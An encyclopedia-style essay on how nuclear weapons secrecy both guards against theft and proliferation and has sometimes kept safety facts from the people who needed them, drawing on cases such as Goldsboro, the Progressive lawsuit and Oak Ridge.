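# Nuclear weapons secrecy and the risk of accidents

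## What is kept secret about nuclear weapons, and what counts as an accident

Nuclear weapons secrecy is the withholding of information about how a state designs, builds, stores, moves and guards its nuclear weapons. Governments withhold this information mainly to stop other states from copying the weapons and to keep thieves, saboteurs and enemy forces from reaching them. But they also withhold facts about fires, crashes and faulty switches, including from some people who could have used those facts to prevent an accident or limit the damage. Secrecy can therefore make nuclear weapons both safer and more dangerous, depending on which facts a government withholds and from whom.

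### The American law

On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the wartime bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. (The Department of Energy now does the Commission's weapons work.) The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and the use of that material to produce power. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American practice, an early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic spying broke during the debate, and the final Act covered nearly everything.

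Most American secrets become secret when an official decides that they should, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists. This rule, known as "born secret" or "born classified", applies to private citizens as well as government employees. Quist points out that a physicist without a clearance could work out Restricted Data at home and then have no right to possess it. The government has invoked this power over private information several times. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government went to court to stop another magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing on the same subject. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that privately generated information about a laser method of separating isotopes was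 Restricted Data.

Regulators have since softened the rule a little. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. The director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Writing about an earlier version of this regulation, Quist doubted whether the Act allows officials so much discretion.

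Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely because President Dwight Eisenhower and American industry wanted reactor technology to circulate. The old law had allowed the Commission to release information only if publication would not adversely affect national defence. Under the new law, the test was whether publication would create "undue risk", so the Commission could weigh a small danger against a benefit. The law also made possible a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. This information mainly concerns the military use of weapons rather than their design, and people in the armed forces can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

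An early revision of the secrecy law created the second category because people who handled weapons could not quickly get permission to read about them, a problem that bears directly on accidents. By the early 1950s the armed forces were storing and maintaining a growing number of weapons, but the 1946 Act did not distinguish between knowing how to handle a bomb and knowing how to design one. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) explains that everyone involved therefore needed a "Q" clearance, the Commission's full clearance, and that the process was too slow for the armed forces because they rotated people so often.

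A clearance is an official finding that someone can be trusted with secrets of a given level, but to see a particular secret the holder must also have a "need to know". The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, applied this principle strictly, giving people only the information their jobs required. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it, a defence official must still certify that a member of the armed forces requires particular Restricted Data to perform his duties. Somebody therefore has to judge in advance what a job requires, which is difficult for information about hazards because a technician may need a certain fact only when something goes wrong.

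Other rules also favour secrecy. Documents containing either category are never declassified automatically with age, as many other classified documents are. The Department of Energy tells reviewers in other agencies that it would rather receive a hundred documents that turn out to be harmless than see one released by mistake, and that nobody is penalized for a needless referral. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or delay the release of information "bearing solely" on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" narrows that last protection considerably. A fault in a warhead's arming switch bears on safety, but it may also interest a saboteur, in which case the prohibition does not clearly apply.

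Britain and the Soviet Union kept comparable secrets by different means. Britain relied mostly on its Official Secrets Acts, which are general laws against spying and leaks. Its own Atomic Energy Act of 1946 contained a narrower restriction on information about atomic plant. Britain also guards American secrets and marks British documents that contain them "ATOMIC". In the Soviet Union, secrecy was normal in all military work. The state left whole weapons towns off public maps, and no publisher could have challenged the secrecy in an independent court. Much less is known about how the Soviet system worked, and Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, remark that historians are still far from a full account of it.

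### Kinds of information and kinds of audience

Nuclear secrecy covers many kinds of information, though people who argue for or against it often treat it as one thing. Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary who released a large body of nuclear records in the 1990s, found that different groups wanted different things released. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group long critical of excessive secrecy, recalls that environmentalists asked for environmental information and arms controllers for the size of the stockpile, while much of the classified material interested nobody.

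Four kinds of information matter for accidents. The first is weapon design, including dimensions, materials and the arrangement of explosives and detonators. The second covers where the weapons are, how many there are, and when and how they move; the Energy Department treats even past storage sites as potentially sensitive. The third covers what a weapon may do if someone drops it or a fire reaches it, and which features are supposed to keep it from exploding. The fourth is the record of what has gone wrong and what inspectors have found.

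Under the federal rules, the mere fact that a weapon has certain safety features, such as a fire-resistant core, is presumed unclassified, while its vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorised use are presumed to be Restricted Data. A citizen can therefore learn that a safeguard exists but not how it might fail, even though knowing how it might fail is usually more useful for judging the risk.

This information has four possible audiences. Workers and other insiders include designers, factory technicians, bomber crews and missile maintainers. Cleared outsiders may see the secrets but do not answer to the organisation that holds them. They include inspectors from another department and legislative committee staff. Other governments include allies who have American weapons on their soil and rivals who want to know where those weapons are. The public includes journalists, people who live near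 a base and, in most cases, the local fire brigade. A government can inform a cleared inspector without informing its rivals, but anything it tells the public reaches them too. The table gives the usual American position on five items.

| Item | Workers and other insiders | Cleared outsiders | Other governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed warhead design | Those who need it, which excludes most handlers | With authorisation and a need to know | Only a partner already advanced in weapon design | Withheld |
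| Storage locations | Those who need them | With authorisation and a need to know | Allies, under an agreement | Generally withheld |
| The fact that a warhead has a fire-resistant core | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Ways to defeat a warhead's safeguards | Those who need them | With authorisation and a need to know | Only under an agreement | Withheld |
| An engineer's analysis of an accident | Those who need it | With authorisation and a need to know | Only under an agreement | Sometimes released decades later, with deletions |

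The last row describes a real document, a memo that Parker Jones wrote in 1969 about a bomber crash eight years earlier. Jones was an engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The memo was secret, classified as Formerly Restricted Data. The writer Eric Schlosser obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013.

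### What counts as an accident

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reproduces the official American definition of a nuclear weapon accident. An accident is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that leads to a nuclear detonation, a non-nuclear explosion or fire in a weapon, radioactive contamination, the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon, a hazard to the public, or an accidental or unauthorised launch or firing that could risk a war. The Pentagon's public list has 32 such accidents between 1950 and 1980.

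Lesser events are called "incidents", and they can still be serious. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a 2008 fire in the silo of a Minuteman III missile in Wyoming. The fire damaged cables leading to the missile, and nobody discovered it for five days. In 2007 an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* reports that the military code for this event was "bent spear", one grade below "broken arrow", the code for an accident.

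The official definition is poorly suited to judging secrecy, which requires narrower terms. It groups a theft by terrorists with a fire on a bomber, and it excludes false alarms unless they lead to a launch.

An accidental nuclear detonation is an unintended release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT, the Department of Defense's threshold. No American weapon has produced one. Several times, however, the conventional explosive around a weapon's plutonium has burned or detonated in a crash. This usually causes plutonium dispersal, the scattering of the radioactive metal, which is most dangerous when inhaled. After a bomber and its refuelling tanker collided over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two bombs detonated when they hit the ground, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later, fire destroyed four bombs in a crash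 near Thule, Greenland, and the contaminated ice, snow, water and debris collected in the clean-up filled 237,000 cubic feet of storage.

A criticality accident is a chain reaction started by mistake when too much fissile material comes together, typically in a factory or laboratory. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, but there is no explosion like that of a bomb. A loss occurs when those responsible no longer have physical control of a weapon or component. The first recorded American accident was a loss. In February 1950, the crew of a failing bomber jettisoned a bomb over the Pacific and then bailed out. In a false alarm, sensors or their operators report an attack that is not taking place. The weapons are undamaged, but the response to the report could be dangerous.

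Unauthorised use differs from all of these because someone deliberately arms or fires a weapon without the authority to do so. The main technical defence is the permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming without the right code. It does not stop a fire from setting off the conventional explosive.

Every type of accident has near misses, in which some safeguards fail and at least one holds. The best-known example is the 1961 crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, described in Jones's memo. By his account, one of the two bombs had four safety mechanisms, the aircraft's break-up and the bomb's fall damaged or activated three of them, and only the fourth, a switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

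### Always and never

Weapon designers use the term "always/never" for the requirement that a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise. These two goals conflict because each switch added to prevent an unintended explosion is one more part that could fail when the order comes. Weaver reports that when Sandia engineers proposed an additional sensing switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

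Crews kept the nuclear material in the earliest weapons apart from the explosive until shortly before use, which largely avoided the conflict between safety and readiness. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the two together, making the weapons quicker to use and easier to maintain, but safety now depended on keeping electrical energy away from the detonators. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set the standard that still essentially applies. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as fire or crushing, where a weapon must stay safe but need not work, the limit is one in a million per accident.

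The yearly chance of an accidental detonation is roughly the number of weapons involved in accidents each year multiplied by the chance that a weapon in an accident detonates. Crews and maintainers mostly influence the first number, while designers and the officials who pay for repairs mostly influence the second. Secrecy can therefore do harm in two ways, by keeping crews and maintainers from learning facts that would help them prevent accidents, and by keeping designers and officials from learning facts that would help them make a detonation less likely when an accident happens.

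Engineers cannot check a figure of one in a million by counting crashes, because there have been far too few. Sandia instead designed weapons to fail predictably. A barrier keeps energy away from the parts needed to detonate the weapon, and a "strong link" in the barrier opens only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", an essential part chosen because heat or shock reliably ruins it. It should fail before the barrier does, leaving the weapon inoperable by the time stray current gets through. The one in a million is thus a requirement backed by physics and component tests, and its credibility depends on knowing how the parts behave in a fire.

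### When withholding a fact lowers the risk

Withholding a particular fact from a particular audience can prevent theft, sabotage, copying or other deliberate misuse, but it can also make accidents more likely or worse. If *B* is the expected harm it prevents and *C* is the expected harm it adds, withholding the fact lowers the total risk only if *B* is greater than *C*.

Both quantities measure the difference that withholding a fact makes. *B* is close to zero if rival states and would-be thieves already know the fact, however alarming the subject, and *C* is close to zero if the audience could not have done anything with it. Suppose a fire can close the arming switch in a certain warhead. Keeping this from the firefighters at the base prevents very little misuse and could lead to deaths, so the secrecy probably fails the test. Keeping it from newspapers is harder to judge, because publication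 might help a saboteur exploit the flaw but might also create public pressure that forces a repair. Intermediate choices include telling a cleared inspector who has the power to insist on the repair.

Nobody can reliably estimate *B* and *C*. There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, and a theft that secrecy prevented leaves little trace. The test is still useful because it prevents people from treating one kind of benefit as a substitute for the other. American weapons officials already reason this way about physical and procedural controls. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) requires anyone who introduces a control for safety, for security or against unauthorised use to check whether it harms the other two.

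Evidence that secrecy has kept thieves away supports a high *B*, but it is not evidence about fires or crashes. Efforts to prevent misuse have not always addressed accidents. Donnell writes that after a military commission called for safer sealed weapons in the late 1950s, the changes were minor, and most were aimed at deliberate misuse by an adversary or an insider. Designers kept assuming, without tests, that soldered joints would open harmlessly in an accident.

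## How secrecy can prevent theft, sabotage and the spread of weapons

Withholding a fact prevents a lot of harm, and so has a high *B*, if it keeps a thief or disloyal insider from learning how a weapon's safeguards work, hides the weapon from people who want to seize or destroy it, or slows a government that wants to build its own.

### Manuals and the hostile insider

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (October 1961) dealt with a recent change in how the armed forces kept their weapons. Bombers and missiles, some of them with allied forces, now stood ready to go within minutes, so more people spent more time near a usable weapon. Sandia's engineers worried about accidents, but they gave special attention to people who might set off a weapon on purpose: saboteurs, the mentally ill, allied units that might take over the weapons, and crews who acted on bad local intelligence or misjudged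 a nearby nuclear accident.

According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, Stevens's own contribution addressed his fear that manuals and courses for military personnel were detailed enough to teach a bad actor how the weapons worked. The report therefore recommended restricting what these included about a weapon's internal functions. Technicians had once needed that detail to repair components in the field, but by 1961 they replaced the whole component instead. The detail was now of little use to them and might help someone detonate a weapon without authority.

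This is a strong case for secrecy because an insider has already passed the fences and guards, and the loading crews would have lost only facts they no longer used. But bomb-disposal teams also trained from technical manuals, and the same report warned that an accident may disable some of a weapon's safeguards. A team dealing with a wreck may therefore need details that a loading crew does not, which is an argument for giving the two groups different manuals. The engineers wanted less detail in the manuals, but they also asked for more detailed accident data, indexed in one place, so that designers could work on the most significant hazards.

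Cryptographers have long argued about how far a safeguard should depend on keeping its design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. A few people can guard a key and change it quickly, but many people learn how a machine works, and replacing it may take years.

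The permissive action link follows the same principle, since its protection is supposed to come from the code. The Sandia engineers described an ideal weapon that an intruder without the code could not use, even with unlimited information, equipment and skill. They thought this ideal was probably unattainable, but believed designers could slow an intruder enough for someone to intervene. When a safeguard falls short of the ideal, hiding how it works may delay an intruder further. That is a good reason to restrict detailed manuals, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that a safeguard exists.

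Obscurity also depends on everyone who has to know the secret keeping it. In May 2021 Foeke Postma of Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources, reported that American soldiers guarding nuclear weapons in Europe had put security details on public flashcard websites, which they were using to memorise long protocols. Some cards identified the shelters that held weapons. Others described cameras and patrols, or gave the words a guard would use to signal that someone was threatening him. Postma found the cards by searching for terms already publicly associated with nuclear weapons. Some had been online since 2013. The cards disappeared after he asked NATO and the American military for comment.

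The information on the cards was worth protecting, but official secrecy prevented very little while the cards were online, and the people relying on it did not know it had failed. Kerckhoffs's reasoning applies here too, because a commander can change a duress word within a day of learning of a leak but cannot easily move an underground vault.

### Hidden locations and movements

Hiding a weapon's location can protect it from enemy attack and theft. Missile submarines depend on this almost entirely, and it works well for them because the ocean is large and they keep moving. It works less well for an air base. For years the Dutch government would neither confirm nor deny that American bombs were stored at Volkel, but former prime minister Ruud Lubbers spoke about them publicly in 2013. According to the National Security Archive, anti-nuclear activists also got through the perimeter easily,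 in a breach that came to light in 2014. Refusing to name the base offered little protection against people who already knew where to go. Hiding which shelters held the bombs was more useful, at least until the flashcards revealed them.

Moving a weapon involves a harder choice because it no longer has fences and permanent guards around it. An armoured convoy can resist an attack but attracts attention, while an unmarked van is less noticeable but has little protection if someone finds out what is inside.

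Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* in late 2011 that Pakistan often moved nuclear weapons and materials through ordinary traffic in civilian-style vehicles without noticeable defences. Their Pakistani and American sources said that the military body in charge of the arsenal made these movements more often after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan that May, because Pakistani officials feared that the United States might try to seize the weapons. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the article as baseless fiction. The account relied heavily on unnamed officials, so it is evidence of what they believed or wanted to convey, but it does not prove that Pakistan moved weapons this way.

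If the account is right, Pakistan moved its weapons in unmarked vans to hide them from the United States, which made them easier for militants to steal. It also added an accident risk, because if a van crashed, the firefighters who reached it would not know what it was carrying.

In 2007, an American crew mistakenly flew six cruise missiles across the country to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. Nobody tried to take them, presumably because no thief knew they were there. But the people responsible for guarding them did not know either, and no sensible security plan would rely on this kind of concealment.

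In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire proposed deciding whether to hide a defence by comparing how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. A hidden defence, such as a covered pit, works best against someone attacking for the first time. It becomes less useful if attacks are frequent and attackers learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It stays useful for longer if the defender can keep changing it without the attackers noticing.

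The case for keeping security arrangements secret is stronger for nuclear weapons than for popular software. Attackers can probe software thousands of times from a safe distance and share what they find. They will probably discover its flaws anyway, while disclosure lets many more people help fix them. Attempts to steal a nuclear weapon are extremely rare, and an intruder who fails may not get the chance to try again or tell anyone what he learned. A warhead also takes years to modify, so a published weakness could remain exploitable for a long time. The Pentagon relied on similar reasoning in 2017 when it stopped publishing the grades from nuclear inspections.

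Publishing a fault in a weapon does not make a fire or a lightning strike any more likely to trigger it, so if accidents were the only concern, disclosure could only help the people who work to prevent or contain them. If a saboteur could exploit the same fault, whether to disclose it depends largely on how much detail those people need. Firefighters usually need far less than a saboteur would.

### Slowing down new nuclear states

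Secrecy about weapon design is mainly meant to slow other governments' efforts to build nuclear weapons. This could prevent accidents as well as wars, because a new nuclear state's first weapons may lack safety devices that took established states decades to develop. For example, United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's unfinished bomb design after the 1991 war thought it so unstable that a rifle bullet or a fall from a desk might set it off. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project on the spread of nuclear weapons, reported this in *The New York Times Magazine* in 1992.

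A country's first nuclear weapons can be fairly safe in storage if their parts are kept separate. American crews stored the nuclear material for the earliest bombs separately, and South Africa also stored its few weapons in parts. The risk rises if a new nuclear state keeps its weapons assembled and on alert before its engineers know how the weapons behave in an accident.

Delay alone does not necessarily improve safety, since it can just postpone the years when a government is inexperienced with nuclear weapons. It lowers the total risk if the government abandons its programme in the meantime, as Iraq and Libya eventually did, or learns safer practices before it builds any weapons. Established nuclear states could help it learn those practices by sharing coded locks and similar devices, but design secrecy can hinder this sharing.

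The Soviet Union obtained the design of the first atomic bomb despite wartime secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Other spies there also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimated that the spying saved one or two years. Most of the work remained, because Soviet scientists still had to check what they received, and the country still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

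By the 1960s, American officials also worried about countries that had no spies in a weapons laboratory. President John Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a study called the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, but the government has deleted much of their content.

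Livermore first gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the next year. They had to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield using only published sources and some unclassified technical help, including computing. Although they could not use classified material, they received Q clearances because any weapon design would be classified as soon as they produced it. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions would not give them hints.

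The group chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because the problem was more interesting. Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. The design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. The two men then presented their work to American officials around the country in the style of a television news programme.

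It is still unclear how well the bomb would have worked. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told the group it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice also described the design as workable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was more sceptical. He cited surviving fragments of a critique by two Livermore reviewers, who found that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the group's figures and thought the group was too confident about the expected yield. Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have produced no more than a few kilotons, if it worked at all, and argued that people should not cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

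His caution seems right, although even a yield that is disappointing by military standards could kill a great many people. The experiment is reasonable evidence that three talented physicists could make a lot of progress without secret documents, but weak evidence about what an ordinary group could do. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

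They also did not have to build anything. The report estimated that facilities to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred employees. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists other requirements, including chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

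### What documents do not carry

Frank told the officials at his briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, later made a similar argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections, they argued that tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams, is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as something that nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could.

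In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi described how the scientists of the Manhattan Project had underestimated the engineering work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller, later a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented", because anyone who returned to the work would have to reinvent much of it.

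If they are right, a stolen document is less valuable than secrecy rules tend to imply, and an experienced person who changes employer or country is more valuable. The spread of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, supports this. In *Secrets*, Bernstein describes how Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, at the end of the Second World War. Zippe knew nothing about centrifuges when the Soviet authorities put him to work on them, but he designed one that was far more efficient than earlier models. After his release in 1956 he attended a conference in the Netherlands, realised that his machine was better than those on display and joined the Western centrifuge industry.

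Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, later became a leading centrifuge producer. According to Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco. These thefts show that secrecy about production technology can fail badly. They also suggest that such secrecy has a higher *B* than secrecy about the general principles of a bomb, because the states gained a way to produce the material they lacked. Acton adds that even with stolen designs, a state would probably have to spend at least a few hundred million dollars to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale. Libya bought centrifuge parts and bomb design documents from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but was still far from having a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003.

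A company can let others use a machine while keeping its design secret. For example, enrichment plants in France and the United States run Urenco's centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement that keeps the design details from the plants' operators.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing a much more general kind of information. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics and no clearance, wanted to show that outsiders could uncover the basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopaedia articles, including one by Teller. His drawings were accurate enough to alarm the government, which asked a federal court to block the article.

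Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the expert witnesses agreed that the article was accurate. Government witnesses said it could help others build a hydrogen bomb, but defence witnesses replied that scientists already knew the information and that anyone could find it in public sources. On 28 March, Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

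The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

There is no good evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A country that knew the basic idea would still have had most of the work to do. The Nth Country physicists had thought that their own, simpler bomb was credible without an explosive test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

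The lawsuit probably made the article more useful to a foreign weapons programme. Without the case, a foreign scientist would have had to decide whether an amateur's drawings were worth taking seriously, but the government's reaction strongly suggested that they were. Bernstein describes a similar problem in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission objected to the *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Hans Bethe, was a leading bomb physicist and was careful about secrets, but the Commission thought that the fact he was writing on the subject at all was revealing.

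A government can avoid confirming secrets by refusing to comment on any claim, true or false. But it must then also stay silent about many harmless facts, and about some that people near an accident would want to know.

### Guarding the material

Treating information as the main barrier can also lead officials to neglect other questions about how weapons spread. Acton gives the example of the laser method of enriching uranium that the American government had classified in 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a commercial plant using the method in 2012. It held that its only responsibility for preventing the spread of weapons was to check how the company handled classified information. It left the larger question, whether building the plant would encourage other countries to seek the technology, to the rest of the government, which ignored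 it. The company's own assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, argued after the war for concentrating on nuclear materials rather than on knowledge in documents. Bernstein takes a similar view because the information needed to make a weapon has long circulated, while fissile material is much harder to obtain. The National Security Archive agrees that access to the material is the most significant barrier, but still thinks design information deserves special protection. These positions are compatible, because secrecy about detailed designs and enrichment technology can delay a weapons programme by months or years, but a government without enough uranium or plutonium cannot build a bomb. Controlling the material also hinders accident prevention less, since a government can guard and measure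 plutonium without hiding from bomber crews how their weapons behave in a fire.

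## How compartments kept safety information from people who needed it

Compartmentalisation raises the risk of accidents when one group of insiders knows about a hazard but a rule or habit keeps them from telling another group, which carries on working without knowing about it. The officials who decide what others need to know may not understand the hazard themselves, so they may not realise that they are withholding a safety warning. But large organisations also lose track of important facts that nobody has classified, so in each case we should ask what would have happened without the secrecy rule.

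### Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Most workers there did not know what the uranium was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, defended this strict need-to-know policy in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962).

The best-known account of the danger this created comes from Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist and told the story in a 1975 lecture and again in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). According to Feynman, staff at Los Alamos were worried about the purity of the uranium they were receiving, and the physicist Emilio Segrè got permission to visit Oak Ridge. Segrè saw workers there moving a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the solution the same way once the uranium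 was enriched, and they saw no reason not to.

The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and they expected never to have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. In an ideal water solution surrounded by more water, less than one kilogram is enough.

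Feynman and his colleagues calculated safe quantities, and he went to Oak Ridge to explain them. An officer objected to telling the plant's staff how a chain reaction worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow safety rules unless they understood the reasons for them. J. Robert Oppenheimer had told him to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The officer thought for a few minutes and gave way, and Feynman lectured the staff on neutrons.

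Other records support the main part of this story. In *Feynman's War* (1998), the historian Peter Galison described how Feynman set storage limits for uranium at different levels of enrichment and insisted on explaining the physics. The green liquid and the officer's hesitation are less certain, because Feynman was telling an entertaining story thirty years later and had not been with Segrè on the first visit. In his account, Segrè also asks whether the solution might explode, though a burst of radiation was the more likely danger.

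Secrecy was the main obstacle here. Physicists elsewhere in the project understood the hazard, the workers could have acted on a warning, and an officer tried to stop Feynman from giving one. Without the secrecy rule, the plant would probably have had safe storage limits from the start. But Oak Ridge had no criticality accident during the war, so this was a danger that Segrè and Feynman caught in time.

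Understanding the physics did not prevent every accident, either. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after criticality accidents in 1945 and 1946 during experiments whose dangers they understood. In June 1958, at an Oak Ridge plant that had had criticality rules for years, enriched uranium solution drained unnoticed into a drum, went critical and irradiated eight workers.

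### Sandia and the armed services

The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories designed American nuclear weapons, but the armed forces stored, moved and flew them, so the designers depended on the military to tell them what the weapons went through. Stevens (2001), who had worked on weapon safety for three decades, describes how often that information failed to reach them in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C stands for safety, security and use control).

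In the mid-1950s, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, began keeping some aircraft on the ground with bombs already loaded. According to its successor, the Air Force Global Strike Command, commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers before they could take off, and eventually aimed to keep a third of the aircraft on alert. The first bombs used this way were the older type, with a separate nuclear capsule. The capsule now sat inside the bomb, in a mechanism that would push it into place during flight.

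Nobody told the Commission about the arrangement, which worried Stevens because the nuclear parts of these bombs did not meet the accepted standard for peacetime deployment. Their electrical systems had also not had the review that a military board gave the new sealed weapons in 1957. The Air Force's safety studies covered only the sealed weapons. The older bombs came up only because heat from the capsules was causing reliability problems in the mechanism. Sandia then added switches to its circuits that would close only when they sensed flight conditions.

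Eric Schlosser, who interviewed many of the engineers for his book *Command and Control*, pointed out in a Q&A with Nextgov that a weapon in a bunker has very different safety characteristics from one on an aircraft moving down a runway. He thought compartments had been very effective at keeping one part of the American security system unaware of what another was doing.

Accident reports did not reliably reach the designers either. In 1957, after the Pentagon asked how to make weapons safer, a Sandia engineer named Carl Carlson began by reviewing past accidents. He found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no suitable channel for telling Sandia's engineers about future accidents. His work helped lead to a joint accident centre, created in 1958.

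The Pentagon considered hundreds of incidents between the summer of 1957 and the spring of 1967 too minor to report to Sandia's safety staff. (Sandia later counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents up to 1968.) Nextgov lists several unreported incidents that sound serious. Corrosion set off explosive bolts that blew a warhead off a Jupiter missile, and smoke poured from the warhead of a Nike missile after a short circuit. Sandia's designs relied on keeping stray electricity away from the detonators, so its engineers needed to study short circuits near warheads.

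The designers had clearances, and some knew far more secret information about the weapons than the officers did. The law did not stop the Air Force from telling them. The more likely obstacle was the need-to-know principle, applied by habit. The Air Force regarded how it flew its bombers as its own business, and nobody in the Pentagon seems to have considered what a designer might learn from a small fire. Stevens does not report that anyone decided to keep the ground alert secret from Sandia.

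Classification was a more direct obstacle to understanding one kind of safety device. Conventional bombs are usually safe because something physically separates the fuse from the explosive, but nuclear weapons relied on interrupting an electrical circuit. The electrical detonators that made this possible stayed secret for many years, which Stevens thought made the principle somewhat harder for people outside the laboratories to appreciate. Naval safety officials long insisted on a part that a commander could physically remove and keep.

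One case suggests that designers could fix problems when information did reach them. In January 1958 an Air Force study group pointed out that anyone who understood the circuits of a new missile warhead could detonate it with a little equipment and time. The group proposed to rely on guards. Robert Peurifoy, the Sandia supervisor responsible for the warhead's electrical system, instead added switches that would stay open until the missile was in flight. By August 1959 the Air Force had kits for modifying the warheads.

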